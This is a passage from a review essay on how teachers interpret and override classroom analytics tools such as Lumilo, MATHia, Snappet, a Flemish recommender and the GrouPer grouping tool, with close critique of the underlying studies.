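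Teachers' reactions also depended on what the software inferred about students. Most had asked to know who was making careless errors, but when an early mock-up labelled students this way, every teacher who tried it disliked having a computer judge motivation. For "misuse", they wanted to know exactly which actions had triggered the label, since they might have to justify it to the student. They minded an opaque method much less when it identified students who were persisting without success, as long as it found them earlier. A mistake of this kind only sends the teacher on a short, unnecessary walk and doesn't risk damaging their relationship with the student, as a false accusation of cheating can.

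These were small groups of teachers who already used such software and had agreed to help design more of it. Their reasons are informative, but the numbers do not show how common each view is among teachers in general.

### What the glasses changed

Teachers who say they know which students need help may be wrong. Holstein and colleagues had earlier observed four teachers in seven classes without a live display. All four reported trying to give most of their time to students they expected to struggle, but the researchers found no significant relationship between the time a student received and either her pretest score or how much she later learned.

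They then had six other teachers wear Lumilo in a computer lab with no students in it, while the screens replayed 40 minutes of work from a real class. The teachers walked around as if the students were there, and spent significantly more time near the seats of "students" who had started with low scores and of those who had learned least in the original class. Lumilo did not use either test, so its indicators evidently reflected something relevant. But the empty room made Lumilo look better than it should, because the teachers had no faces, raised hands or misbehaviour to respond to and little to go on except the display.

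The classroom experiment, published in 2018, is better evidence. It involved 286 middle-school students in 18 classes with eight teachers, and it compared three conditions:

- The teacher wore Lumilo with all its indicators.
- The teacher wore glasses that supported basic monitoring, without the advanced analytics.
- The teacher taught as usual, without glasses.

The middle condition was necessary because students may work harder when they think the teacher can see their screens. Holstein told The Hechinger Report that just wearing the glasses might have a substantial effect, and it seems to have had one. Students gamed the tutoring software less when their teacher wore either kind of glasses, and without the middle condition this drop would have been attributed to Lumilo. The 2018 paper, which Tes quotes, suggests that awareness of being monitored may have motivated the students.

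On tests outside the software, students whose teachers had the full version learned more than students in either of the other conditions. The gap between students who began with more knowledge of the subject and those who began with less also narrowed. Because average learning rose, the gap cannot have narrowed only because the stronger students did worse.

According to Holstein and colleagues, the narrower gap in learning seemed to come from how teachers spent their time. Without Lumilo, they divided it fairly evenly between students with more and less prior knowledge. With Lumilo, they shifted it sharply towards students with less. The experiment varied whether teachers used the glasses, not how they divided their time, so this explanation is less certain than the effect. The study also included only eight teachers, all using a new device with researchers close by. But the result matters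 for arguments about fairness, because the gap in learning was wider when teachers divided their time more evenly.

### Alerts that meant something else

During the year they brought Lumilo into 30 classrooms, Holstein and colleagues also saw teachers reinterpret what it showed. One teacher noticed an alert suggesting that a student was abusing hints. This seemed out of character, so the teacher went over and found that the student was colour-blind. The student could not tell the green that marked correct answers from the red that marked wrong ones, and had been relying on hints instead. In another class, a usually diligent student had been idle for over five minutes and turned out to be playing video games. The teacher asked how the student was feeling, heard about a break-up the weekend before, and let the student take the day off from mathematics.

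The indicators had described both students' behaviour correctly. The teachers overrode the obvious explanation for it, which they could do only because they went to look. The first teacher believed hint abuse was out of character for the student, and could just as easily have dismissed the alert for that reason and left the student guessing. Nobody counted how often teachers dismissed alerts in this way.

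A favourable symbol could mislead too. One teacher told a student that she had a smiley face but was still having trouble with variables on both sides of an equation. A student can have a low error rate over ten actions and still struggle with one type of step.

Seeing more of what the tutoring software did, including its limits, also made some teachers want more control over it. Lumilo gave them no way to change the software. One teacher said teachers should be able to answer a student who asks why she must do twenty problems before moving on when a classmate did two. Another wanted to correct alerts that were wrong, and suggested letting students contest the software's estimates, with the teacher reviewing each case.

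### What teachers using tutoring software say they do

Lumilo was a research prototype. MATHia, the successor to Cognitive Tutor, has over 600,000 users in American schools. Its live dashboard, LiveLab, shows each student's recent progress and whether she is working or idle. After helping a student, a teacher can press a "Mark as Helped" button. Researchers can use these records to study whom teachers help when no researcher is in the room.

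Jin and colleagues first interviewed nine middle-school mathematics teachers, six of whom had used MATHia. All watched a demonstration of Lumilo so that they would share the same definitions of words such as "idle". The teachers most often named idleness and misuse as reasons they would go to a student's desk. One teacher would deal with inactivity first and then with learning difficulties, by finding the step that had gone wrong. Teachers seldom offered more than a word of praise when told that a student was doing well.

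Teachers also gave several reasons for not acting on an alert. One thought that students can solve 70% of their problems with teammates, and preferred to listen before stepping in. Another took a large number of idle signals as a sign of a flaw in the lesson, and would replan it on the spot. A third would not assume that a frowning student was idle, and added that students need a break on some days.

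The teachers also wanted to spread their attention across the class. One said that education should be "extremely, extremely fair", which is hard in a class of 32. Another thought that a student who had already received help twice in a lesson should probably wait for a one-to-one session later, so that others got a turn. Some said they used recent visits as a tie-breaker, so if two students needed help, they would go to the one they had not just seen.

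### Who got help in 14 classes

In the MATHia records, by contrast, teachers logged help more often for students they had helped before. Jin and colleagues analysed 1.4 million actions by 339 students in 14 classes at ten American schools during 2022–23. They divided the records into class sessions, which averaged 38 minutes, and counted each student in each session separately, for a total of 9,565 student-sessions. Teachers logged help in 6.8% of student-sessions for students they had helped before and in 2.6% for the others.

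Part of this difference comes from things other than teachers returning to the same student. If one teacher presses the button often and another hardly ever does, the first teacher's students will have more earlier help on record and also more help today. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between classes and students, idleness, late starts and session size, earlier help multiplied the odds of help by 1.32 (the odds ratio). The two unadjusted percentages give an odds ratio of about 2.7, so the adjustments remove most of the raw difference.

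Idleness in the same session had an odds ratio of 2.74. For a student with a 2.6% chance of logged help, earlier help would raise the chance to about 3.4% and idleness to about 6.8%. The title of the paper calls help "sticky", but a student's behavior that day predicted a visit much better than earlier help did.

Even the 1.32 may overstate the effect of habit. The model includes a constant tendency for each student to attract help, and in the usual version this tendency is assumed to be unrelated to the other predictors, such as earlier help. But students who need a lot of help are more likely to have had some before, so the estimate for earlier help probably still includes some lasting need.

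Jin and colleagues also report that about half the students received all the logged help. This is less unequal than it sounds because the records contain only 364 student-sessions with help, or about one per student over the year. If teachers had distributed that many visits at random, about a third of the students would still have received none. Those who did get help averaged about two logged visits in a year of roughly 28 sessions.

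Teachers must also have made far more visits than they logged. With about 15 students in a session, the data cover roughly 600 class sessions, so teachers logged fewer than one visit per 38-minute mathematics class on average. The researchers had chosen these classes because their teachers used the button relatively often, so other classes would presumably have logged even fewer visits.

This makes it unclear what the button recorded. Perhaps teachers pressed it mainly after a long conversation, or for students they meant to check on again. The logs could then show repeated help for the same students even if the teacher had visited everybody. If teachers stopped logging repeat visits, the logs could also miss a real habit of returning to the same few students. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that missing records could bias the result in either direction.

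The contrast with the interviews is weaker than it looks, because three of the nine teachers had not used MATHia and the interviews may not describe what teachers in the 14 classes did. Returning to the same student can also be fair. A student who cannot add fractions will need help in October and again in November, and Jin and colleagues say their data cannot separate such lasting needs from habit, a student's readiness to ask, or a seating plan that keeps the teacher near the same tables. Jin says in AlphaGalileo's *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly* that teachers have their own definitions of fairness, and the Lumilo experiment gives some support to those who do not define it as equal time.

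The paper suggests dashboards that list students the teacher has not visited lately, and possibly soft limits on repeated visits. A list would help a teacher who has forgotten a quiet student. Limits are riskier because they resemble the time-management system that Lumilo's teachers refused. They would also take help from the students who need it most if repeated visits mostly reflect lasting need.

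### Were the teachers ignoring the data?

Idleness predicted help, which suggests that teachers paid some attention to what the software recorded. Jin, Borchers and colleagues found the same pattern in a second analysis, *Who to Help?* (2025). They divided class time into 15-minute slices and examined which students received help in the slices where they were idle, struggling, misusing the software or doing well. They also examined which students asked the software for a hint.

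| In the same 15 minutes | Odds ratio for teacher's help (95% interval) | Odds ratio for asking for a hint (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 3.26 (1.42–7.50) | 0.93 (0.62–1.38) |
| Struggle | 0.78 (0.22–2.75) | 2.46 (1.37–4.43) |
| Misuse | 0.79 (0.28–2.23) | 1.11 (0.75–1.64) |
| Doing well | 0.81 (0.32–2.02) | 1.11 (0.79–1.56) |
| Asked for a hint | 1.70 (1.37–2.11) | – |

Teachers went to students who had stopped working, while struggling students tended to ask the software for help. The 2025 paper concludes that teachers may respond to visible disengagement and overlook students who are stuck but still busy. This is plausible, since a student typing wrong answers looks much like one typing right answers.

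But the evidence for this is thin. The interval for struggle runs from 0.22 to 2.75, so struggling students may have been anywhere from far less likely than others to get help to more than twice as likely. Students who asked for hints did get more help from teachers, which suggests that teachers reached at least some of those having difficulty.

It is also unclear whether teachers could see an indicator of struggle. The researchers computed struggle themselves from the logs. According to AlphaGalileo's press release, teachers could see all the data in the study on their dashboards, but the 2025 paper confirms this only for idleness. If LiveLab showed idleness prominently and struggle less clearly or not at all, teachers who followed it closely would produce the pattern in the table.

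Yet the link with idleness does not prove that teachers followed it either, because they can see an idle student without any software. Help can also cause idleness as these studies measure it, since a student listening to her teacher is not touching the keyboard. Neither study records which came first within the session or slice, so teachers' visits may have caused some of the idleness they seem to respond to.

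The two analyses should not count as separate confirmations, because they use nearly the same records. The 2025 paper covers 358 students in 15 classes, and the 2026 paper leaves out one of those classes. The research is also not independent of the products. Aleven, who helped design Lumilo, co-wrote both papers, and one of his co-authors on the 2025 paper works for Carnegie Learning, which makes MATHia. Both studies also drew on a grant, described in IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024), that pays Carnegie Mellon about $2 million to develop and pilot a new smart-glasses tool by June 2027.

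Across sessions, however, a student who had been idle in one session was slightly less likely to get help in the next, by about 10% on Jin and colleagues' reading of their 2026 model. They suggest that teachers treat idleness as a passing problem and deal with it on the spot, but follow up with students they have already helped. The logs are also consistent with a much more worrying explanation, that some teachers give up on students who are often idle.

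The same model gave no clear evidence that help reduced idleness in the next session. Jin and colleagues infer that earlier idleness affects later help and not the reverse, but the estimates for the two directions were −0.10 and −0.05, and they found no significant difference in size when they tested for one.

One result does suggest that teachers were responding to progress. Students who had recently acquired new skills, by the researchers' measure, were less likely to get help in the next session. A habit of returning to the same desks would not, alone, explain this.

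### Did the help last?

Within a session, students who received help acquired slightly more new skills, with a correlation of about 0.13. In the following session, earlier help made no detectable difference. Jin and colleagues suggest that teachers may choose students who would otherwise learn less, that the next session may cover other skills, and that some help may amount to giving the student the answer.

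There is a further reason, which lies in how they measured learning. They did not use Bayesian knowledge tracing, in which every right or wrong answer changes the estimate. Their "additive factors model" predicts the chance that a student will answer a step correctly from three quantities:

log-odds of a correct answer = student's general level + easiness of the skill + 0.0092 × earlier practice opportunities on that skill

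A skill counts as newly acquired when the predicted chance first exceeds 80%. Each student's general level is a single number for the whole dataset, so within a skill the prediction rises only with the amount of practice, at the same rate whether the student gets the steps right or wrong.

The rate is also so slow that a student with a predicted chance of 70% needs about 59 more practice opportunities to reach 80%. If a teacher explained negative numbers so well that a student never made the same mistake again, the estimate for that skill would hardly change. But a strong student who meets an easy new skill may start above 80% and be credited with it almost at once.

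So the finding that help did not predict new skills later is poor evidence that help had no lasting effect. It mostly shows that students who received help did not go on to practise more, or to meet more skills that the model predicted would be easy for them. The same weakness affects the within-session correlation and the finding that teachers moved away from students who were making progress.

The 2025 analysis used a related model that allows each student a separate learning rate. Students who were more likely to get help learned a little faster, but the correlation was only 0.125, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Help may have sped up their learning, or teachers may have preferred to help students who responded well to it. Students' initial proficiency was not significantly related to help, so teachers do not seem to have concentrated on those who started out weakest.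 The four teachers whom Holstein and colleagues observed without Lumilo had not done so either.

### Does it matter whether teachers look?

If attention to the data improves teaching, getting more teachers to look at it should help students. Researchers tested this in ASSISTments between August and December 2024, with teachers who were new to the platform. After creating their first assignment, a randomly chosen half of the teachers saw a pop-up message encouraging them to open the report on it. The report uses colours to show which problems each student solved alone, solved with hints, or could not solve without seeing the answer.

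In ordinary records from the year before, students completed 63% of the work on average when the teacher opened the assignment's report and 31% when she did not. Opening the report may not explain this large gap. Conscientious teachers probably both open reports and get their students to finish, and a teacher has little reason to open a report on an assignment that hardly anybody did.

Among the 330 teachers in the main analysis, the pop-up raised the share who opened the report from 63% to 75%. On the next assignment, an average of 49% of students finished in the group whose teachers had seen the pop-up, compared with 41% in the other group. This difference was only just statistically significant. The pop-up had no detectable effect on students' performance, measured against that of earlier students on the same problems.

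The researchers wanted to estimate the effect of opening the report as well as the effect of the message. Their method assumes that the message works only by getting more teachers to open the report. If so, the extra 12 or 13 teachers in every hundred who opened it must account for the whole gain of 8 percentage points in the average completion rate, and each would have to raise her class's rate by more than 60 points. The researchers consider an effect that large unrealistic. The range of effects compatible with the data starts at 2 points and extends beyond what is possible.

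Chance may explain much of this, since 330 teachers is a small sample for such an indirect method. The message may also have affected teachers who would have opened the report anyway, for instance by getting them to read it properly. When the analysis counted individual students instead of averaging over teachers, the estimated effect on completion was close to zero and not significant. The result is mild evidence that prompting new teachers to look at the report gets more homework finished, and it shows no sign that students learned more.

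It also does not show what teachers did after they looked. Some may have reminded students who had not finished, and others may have gone over the hardest problem in class. In Lumilo's experiment, the teacher could act while the student was still stuck, and the gains appeared on tests of learning. It is reasonable to guess that timing made the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show this. Live dashboards in Dutch classrooms have also changed how teachers distribute feedback.

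### Changing the software's pairs

Teachers in both the Lumilo and MATHia interviews wanted students to help one another, and some of the Lumilo teachers wanted the software to suggest who could tutor whom. Pair-Up, another dashboard for classes that use tutoring software, proposes pairs of students and lets the teacher change them, which is an override in the strict sense.

A teacher may well base a change on information that the software lacks. One of the nine teachers Jin and colleagues interviewed sometimes pairs a student who is still learning English with a classmate who can explain the mathematics in Spanish. Software that matches students only by the skills they have mastered might separate them. But a teacher might also keep pairing a quiet, capable student with the same disruptive classmate because it makes the lesson easier to run, even though it puts the quiet student at some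 disadvantage.

Records of both the proposed and the final pairs would show where the teacher and the software disagreed, which the MATHia logs cannot show. They would not show which pair was better for the students. To find that out, a school could let the teacher mark the changes she wants and then make only a random half of them, although few teachers would be happy to leave two students together when they are sure the pair will not work.

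## How Dutch and Flemish teachers adapt adaptive practice software

In Dutch primary schools, adaptive software mostly makes small decisions, such as which exercise a child does next on a topic the teacher has just explained to the whole class. Unlike Pair-Up, it seldom gives teachers a proposal to accept or reject. But teachers can change the goals and levels within which the software chooses, act on its reports in their own way, or leave the dashboard closed. The best-studied product is Snappet. *Schooled by Dashboards?* (Kerssens, 2023) reports that 2,800 primary schools use it, 45% of the Dutch total. *Primary School Teacher Perspectives on Effective Dashboard Use in the Classroom* (van Kessel, Molenaar and colleagues, 2025) cites only 40% for all adaptive software combined, so the exact share is uncertain.

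### A lesson with Snappet

*The equalizing effect of teacher dashboards on feedback in K-12 classrooms* (Knoop-van Campen, Wise and Molenaar, 2021) is based on observations of arithmetic lessons that followed a common Dutch pattern. The teacher first explains a new learning goal to the whole class. All students then do the same set of about 25 problems on their tablets, so that the teacher can see whether the class has understood. Students who finish go on to adaptive problems, which the software picks for each student, while the teacher helps individuals.

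Snappet picks these problems with a variant of the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Each student has a rating and so does each problem, and the difference between them gives the chance of a correct answer. In the standard Elo rule, the student's rating changes after every answer:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K sets the size of the steps. Snappet chooses problems that the student has a 75% chance of getting right, so a right answer adds 0.25K to the rating and a wrong one subtracts 0.75K. Three right answers and one wrong one therefore roughly cancel out. Cognitive Tutor keeps a student on a section until an estimate passes 0.95, whereas Snappet keeps adjusting the difficulty. Once the rating has settled, strong and weak students alike should get about three in four adaptive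 problems right, so it is normal for a teacher to see a quarter of any student's adaptive answers in red.

During the lesson, the dashboard shows a row of coloured circles for each student. Green means a right answer, red means a wrong one, and the two together mean a right answer at the second attempt. An icon beside the student's name shows growth, turning green if the student is making progress compared with earlier work and red if not. Another screen shows a status label, from "far below average" to "far above average", based on the student's percentile among Dutch students in the same year group. The comparison includes only students who use Snappet, so the average is not quite a national one. The label may also matter beyond the lesson, since Dutch primary schools advise on each child's secondary-school track.

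The software also sets each student a target level, which is the level it predicts the student can reach. According to Kerssens, it bases this prediction on the student's own results after about 600 tasks in a subject. A student with a low target can therefore be on target but far below average. Teachers can raise or lower the target by hand, which is the clearest override Snappet offers. They can also replace a learning goal, give a student other material, or let some students work longer than others on one part of the lesson.

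### What teachers did after looking

Molenaar and Knoop-van Campen (2017), in *Teacher dashboards in practice*, observed 38 teachers at eight schools, each for one 50-minute mathematics lesson. An observer in the classroom could see the teacher's dashboard and noted each time the teacher consulted it and what she did next. After the lesson, the observer asked the teacher what knowledge she had used to interpret it each time.

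The teachers looked at the dashboard 317 times, an average of just over eight times a lesson, with a range of 2 to 22. More than two-thirds of the time, they looked while students were practising on their own. *How teacher characteristics relate to how teachers use dashboards*, by van Leeuwen, Knoop-Van Campen and colleagues, also found large differences between teachers. According to van Kessel and colleagues' summary of that paper, age, gender, motivation and teaching experience were not directly related to dashboard use.

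| What the teacher did after looking | Times | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave feedback | 118 | 37% |
| Gave extra instruction | 90 | 28% |
| Took no visible action | 82 | 26% |
| Changed the learning material | 17 | 5% |
| Changed the pace | 10 | 3% |

Only the last two rows come close to an override, and together they account for 27 decisions in 38 lessons. Like the algebra teachers who used Cognitive Tutor, these teachers rarely changed what students worked on. Mostly they did ordinary teaching alongside the software, such as reminding a student to carry a number. Molenaar and Knoop-van Campen suggest that when teachers did nothing, they had often used the dashboard to confirm what they already thought. In the interviews, teachers who had not acted often said that the class was progressing properly, or that they had examined the errors and seen no immediate need to step in.

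Teachers drew most often on their knowledge of the individual student, in 66 of the 317 consultations. A teacher who knows that a boy is usually very accurate, for example, can better judge whether his unusual pace signals trouble. In another 56 cases the teacher analysed the kind of error a student had made, and in 34 she considered an agreement with the class about how to work. Teachers gave these explanations after the lesson, when an observer asked for them, so some may be tidier than their thinking at the time. Nobody checked whether a teacher's knowledge of the child helped her read the screen more accurately.

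Teachers who looked at the dashboard more often also used more kinds of knowledge and took more kinds of action. The group that looked least averaged about two kinds of action, and the group that looked most averaged about four. The researchers connect this with more varied teaching, but part of the difference is arithmetic, because a teacher who looks at the dashboard twice cannot take four kinds of action afterward.

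### What became more equal

In the 2017 study, when teachers acted without looking at the dashboard, they mostly helped low-ability students, but after looking at it they more often helped students of middle and high ability. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

Knoop-van Campen, Wise and Molenaar examined the question more closely in 35 lessons by 35 teachers. Their lessons probably overlap with those of the 2017 study, because both samples come from eight schools and include eight male teachers, with nineteen years' experience on average. Observers recorded 372 pieces of feedback to individual students. They classed 210 as "dashboard-prompted", because the teacher had just looked at the screen, and 162 as "human-prompted", because the teacher was acting on their own initiative or answering a question. The researchers used scores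 on a national arithmetic test to divide the students into the top quarter, the middle half and the bottom quarter.

The observers also recorded the type of feedback. Task feedback is about the answer, such as pointing out that the student forgot to carry a digit. Process feedback is about how the student works, such as a reminder to read the explanation before starting. Many researchers consider process feedback more useful for learning, but teachers give it less often.

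Without the dashboard, low-ability students received 61 pieces of task feedback and 4 of process feedback (6% process), while high-ability students received 27 and 9 (25% process). After teachers had looked at the dashboard, all three ability groups received roughly as much process as task feedback. However, the way teachers divided the total amount of feedback among the groups did not differ significantly with and without the dashboard (p = 0.132), so the study does not show that dashboards led teachers to share their attention more evenly.

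Even the result about the mix is fragile. The contrast between low- and high-ability students depends on 13 process remarks. The researchers tested each source of feedback separately and found a significant link with ability for human-prompted feedback (a rank correlation of −0.15) but not for dashboard-prompted feedback (−0.08). They did not test whether the two correlations differ. The standard error of the difference is about 0.10, by a rough calculation from the published p-values, so the gap of 0.07 could easily be chance. The comparison is also partly between different teachers, because ten gave only dashboard-prompted feedback and three gave only human-prompted feedback.

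A larger study from the same group, *How Teachers integrate Dashboards into their Feedback Practices* (Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar, 2020), does not show the general shift towards process feedback either. It recorded 3,410 pieces of feedback by 45 teachers in 65 arithmetic and spelling lessons. The table combines the 2020 figures for feedback that teachers initiated and feedback that answered questions, to match the categories of the 2021 study.

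| Type of feedback | 2021 study, after dashboard | 2021 study, human-prompted | 2020 study, after dashboard | 2020 study, human-prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 44% | 85% | 36% | 30% |
| Process | 48% | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| Personal (such as praise) | 8% | 2% | 28% | 28% |
| Other | 0% | 1% | 8% | 11% |

In the 2020 data, process feedback was slightly less common after teachers looked at the dashboard than when they had not. Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar nevertheless conclude that dashboards stimulate process feedback, but this holds only in comparison with feedback teachers gave on their own initiative, and the difference is small (28% against 26%). The observers did not record a type for a quarter of the dashboard-prompted feedback, and if all of that was about process, the share would rise to 46%. The two studies also counted feedback very differently. The 2020 observers recorded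 about 42 human-prompted remarks per lesson, while the 2021 study recorded fewer than five, perhaps partly because it left out feedback that was not for a particular student.

Neither study included lessons without a dashboard, so even the "human-prompted" feedback came from teachers who had one and may have divided their work with it in mind. In the usual Dutch lesson, the teacher may gather the weaker students for extra instruction while the others practise. She can see directly how the weaker students are doing, so she has more reason to check the dashboard for the others. Feedback given after checking the dashboard would then go more to middle- and high-ability students, even if the dashboard had not changed how much help each group got in total.

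It is also unclear whether an equal mix is fairer. Knoop-van Campen, Wise and Molenaar acknowledge that some research suggests weaker students benefit more from specific corrections. Others argue that a student who hears only about her errors gets less challenge than her classmates, and so fewer opportunities to succeed. The study did not measure learning, so it cannot show which view is right.

### Looking all the time or at set moments

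Teachers also varied in how they fitted the dashboard into lessons. In 13 of the 65 lessons in the 2020 study, they gave no feedback prompted by the dashboard, although their classes used the software daily. In 15 lessons they gave such feedback in separate blocks, and in the other 37 they alternated it with other feedback. Overall, the dashboard prompted 18% of feedback.

Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar interpret the mixed pattern as a sign that teachers have made the dashboard part of their routine, and say that these teachers gave more effective feedback. Task feedback made up 41% of dashboard-prompted feedback in mixed lessons and 22% in blocked ones. But the researchers rank process feedback and feedback on how students monitor their own work as the most effective types, and these together made up 32% in mixed lessons and 42% in blocked ones. Teachers who look at the dashboard only at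 set moments, as in the blocked lessons, may therefore be using it sensibly and are not necessarily beginners.

### A screen built around performance

Kerssens, a media scholar at Utrecht University, argues that the dashboard can influence teachers before they begin to interpret it. The screen shows only what the software has recorded, in colours that mark some results as good and others as bad. Stars, target levels, percentiles and growth charts encourage teachers to compare results and improve them, for instance by moving a student from "below average" to "average". Teachers still make the decisions, but the software sets the aim of raising measured performance. In Kerssens's view, this pushes teachers towards the role of a manager, and their own judgement about good teaching may count for less.

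Kerssens accepts that teachers interpret what the dashboard shows, and cites the classroom studies as evidence that they do not follow the software blindly. But the studies treat the dashboard as a neutral instrument, and Kerssens objects that it may already have influenced what knowledge about a student comes to a teacher's mind.

This claim about teachers rests mainly on an analysis of screens. Kerssens used screenshots, the user manual and an informal interview with one teacher, and calls for more observation and interviews to find out how dashboards affect decisions. Kerssens also traces the emphasis on performance to a Dutch government programme that influenced primary schools from 2007, before such dashboards became popular, which makes it harder to blame Snappet in particular. A teacher who concentrates on scores may be doing what her school already expected. Kerssens argues that the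 dashboard intensifies this performance culture by bringing it into every lesson.

### What teachers say they change

Van Kessel and colleagues asked 26 teachers at nine Dutch primary schools what they need in order to use a dashboard well. Eighteen of the teachers used Snappet, and the others used similar products. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and counted fragments of conversation rather than teachers, so the results show a range of practices and reasons but not how common each one is. Teachers who avoid dashboards were probably less likely to volunteer.

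Some of the practices teachers described override the software in the strict sense. Teachers set goals and target levels for individual students by hand, and one said she sometimes replaces a goal that students have reached with one from another lesson. One reason for such changes was that the software's lessons do not always suit the class. One teacher found that the software sometimes left out steps she considered necessary for reaching a goal. Another welcomed the guidance but wanted to "continue to look critically" and be able to adjust the goals. Several wanted to know more about how the software makes its decisions, and some admitted they knew nothing about it.

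Teachers also used the dashboard for conversations with students. Some went through results with individual students and agreed on personal goals for the coming period, and some showed the dashboard on the classroom whiteboard. Children may read a report meant for teachers differently, and one teacher worried that students would draw the wrong conclusions. Others did not want everyone's answers on the board, partly because of the comments that might follow. A red circle that prompts a teacher to help a student may embarrass that student if the whole class can see it.

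"Sometimes, I choose not to act," one teacher said, adding that she had really had to learn this. Teachers said they interpreted the data by considering a student's level and personality, or how long children of that age can concentrate. These accounts fit the classroom observations, but Molenaar and Knoop-van Campen worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

### Recommendations that Flemish teachers passed over

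With Snappet, the teacher decides how to act on the dashboard. Researchers in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, went further and built a recommender that suggests material for the whole class. In *Teacher-centric educational recommender systems in K12 practice*, Bhatt, Verbert and Van Den Noortgate (2025) studied how six teachers used it. The researchers had added it to an online portal that the teachers already used. The portal offers single activities, such as a reading game or a video, and "learning tracks", which are series of activities that can branch depending on how a student does.

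The recommender works in four steps:

1. A neural network, trained on records of what 8,556 students had opened, estimates how likely each student in the class is to open each item.
2. The software averages these probabilities over the class.
3. It removes items that it would recommend to only one student.
4. It shows the teacher the remaining items with the highest averages, up to 50 of them.

This predicts what students will *open*, which is only loosely related to what they need to learn. The average also hides differences within the class. An activity that every student has a 50% chance of opening gets the same score as one that half the class will certainly open and the other half will never open. The third step can remove the item that would suit one unusual student.

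Four of the six teachers taught at primary schools and two at secondary schools. Each first made a short lesson while thinking aloud, then prepared three more on subjects of her choice, one without the recommender and two with it. She then gave her opinion in an interview and a survey. The teachers used their own classes and subjects, but the researchers had set the task, and all six were active users of the portal with an interest in personalised learning.

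The teachers judged suggestions first by subject and difficulty. The subject was mostly right, but items were often at the wrong level. Teachers repeatedly opened a recommended item, looked through it and clicked away, usually because it was too hard. Two teachers attributed the mismatch to the wide range of ability in their classes and their students' generally lower level. A third doubted that the software could do much better, since one school's second-year English class may be far weaker than another's.

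They also passed over the kind of surprising suggestions that recommenders for films or books try to include, because they had a curriculum to follow and little room for anything else. A teacher preparing a lesson on Belgium got material on the king, the provinces and the neighbouring countries, and found it stressful because she wanted to make just one track. Another wanted one topic at three levels and thought that 20 items were already too many. Sometimes the software recommended another version of a teacher's own material.

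Most of the suggestions they used were single activities, which they built into their own lessons. Two teachers looked for complete tracks to save time, but found the learning tools in the tracks more useful than the lessons. One of them found a track on continents, replaced two activities that would not open, and used the result with a colleague, but it did not save the time she had hoped for. When activities were too difficult, the other looked in the tool they came from and found easier ones. A third teacher saved a hard activity to use later with her advanced students.

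On average, the teachers rated the quality of the recommendations at 2.9 out of 5, but their intention to use the system at 5.1 out of 7. In the interviews, four of the six said they were not satisfied with the system, while the other two saw it as a promising first step. Teachers could therefore be willing to use the recommender without trusting its current suggestions.

Bhatt and colleagues did not test whether the rejected activities were too hard. While building their lessons, the teachers pictured typical students for each branch, such as the advanced ones, and judged activities with those students in mind. A teacher may know from long experience that an exercise is too hard for her class, or she may expect too little of students she considers weak. Only the students' work on the rejected activities could show which was the case, and the students never received those activities.

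### Correcting the tool or being led by it

Teachers in both countries appropriated the software, meaning that they used it in their own ways. This can be seen as teachers correcting the tool with local knowledge, or as the dashboard changing what they pay attention to, even when they believe they are in charge. *Designing a Human-Centred Learning Analytics Dashboard In-Use* by Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues (2024) uses two terms from design theory, "instrumentalization" for users adapting a tool and "instrumentation" for a tool shaping how its users think and act. Both can happen at once, and the researchers found both among five nursing teachers who shared a dashboard.

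The Flemish teachers support the first reading most clearly, because they rejected suggestions on grounds that the recommender handled badly, such as the level of their own class and the demands of the curriculum. The Dutch teachers who replaced goals, or who interpreted a student's pace using what they knew about the student, also added information that the software lacked. No study here compared the teachers' judgement with how the students later did, so we don't know whether what they added was accurate.

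The way Dutch teachers interpreted the dashboard gives some support to the second reading. In 157 of the 317 consultations in the 2017 study, they reasoned from students' errors or from the progress of a student or the class, both of which the dashboard displays. Knoop-van Campen, Wise and Molenaar also attribute the extra process feedback in their study to the layout, which shows progress at a glance but puts the details of an error on a separate screen. If they are right, the placement of error details affected the feedback teachers gave children.

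The comparison with Lumilo supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Teachers who wore Lumilo shifted their attention towards students with less prior knowledge. When teachers looked at Snappet, whose main screen shows everybody's progress, the feedback they gave afterwards may have gone somewhat more to middle- and high-ability students. However, the teachers started from different habits, since the Dutch teachers already favoured low-ability students when acting on their own initiative. Both displays may therefore have drawn attention to students whom the teacher would otherwise have helped less, which is a reason not to assume that being led by a dashboard is always bad.

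Both readings can apply to the same decision. Suppose a girl's growth chart falls below the dotted line that marks her expected progress, and her teacher lowers the target level because he knows her father is in hospital. He has corrected the software using information it could not have had. But he looked into her case because her chart had dropped, and he might have overlooked a classmate with the same trouble at home whose chart had not.

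## Why teachers distrust a recommendation: a grouping tool in Israel and later surveys

The Flemish recommender suggested material for a whole class. GrouPer, a tool from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, sorts students within a class into groups according to which questions they got wrong. A teacher may find a student she considers excellent in a group that needs help. She has some reason to doubt the placement, because it is based on one questionnaire and she has known the student for months, but she may also be reluctant to change her mind.

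GrouPer is part of PeTeL, a free learning platform that serves about a thousand science teachers. Nazaretsky's doctoral thesis, *Learning Analytics for Personalization in Blended Learning Environments for Science Teaching*, reports that over a hundred of them were using GrouPer and a companion tool for grading open answers. In *Empowering Teachers with AI*, Nazaretsky, Bar and colleagues (2021) describe how they designed GrouPer with science teachers, starting with interviews. By contrast, *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023), a review of 108 papers, found that teachers and students had only limited involvement in design. Because GrouPer's designers did consult teachers, a lack of consultation does not easily explain why teachers distrusted it.

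### How the tool forms groups

*High school physics teachers' professional noticing in the context of group-oriented learning* (Levy, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of the grouping tool for twelfth-grade physics. Several hundred students answered an 18-item questionnaire on how charged particles move in a magnetic field. The researchers dropped one unsuitable item and used about 300 students' answers to form the groups.

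GrouPer uses k-means clustering, a common method for finding groups of similar cases. In its standard form, it works as follows:

1. The software treats each student as a list of scores, one per question.
2. It starts with a set number of provisional profiles, which are also lists of scores.
3. It assigns each student to the nearest profile, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared differences.
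4. It replaces each profile with the average scores of the students assigned to it, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the groups stop changing.

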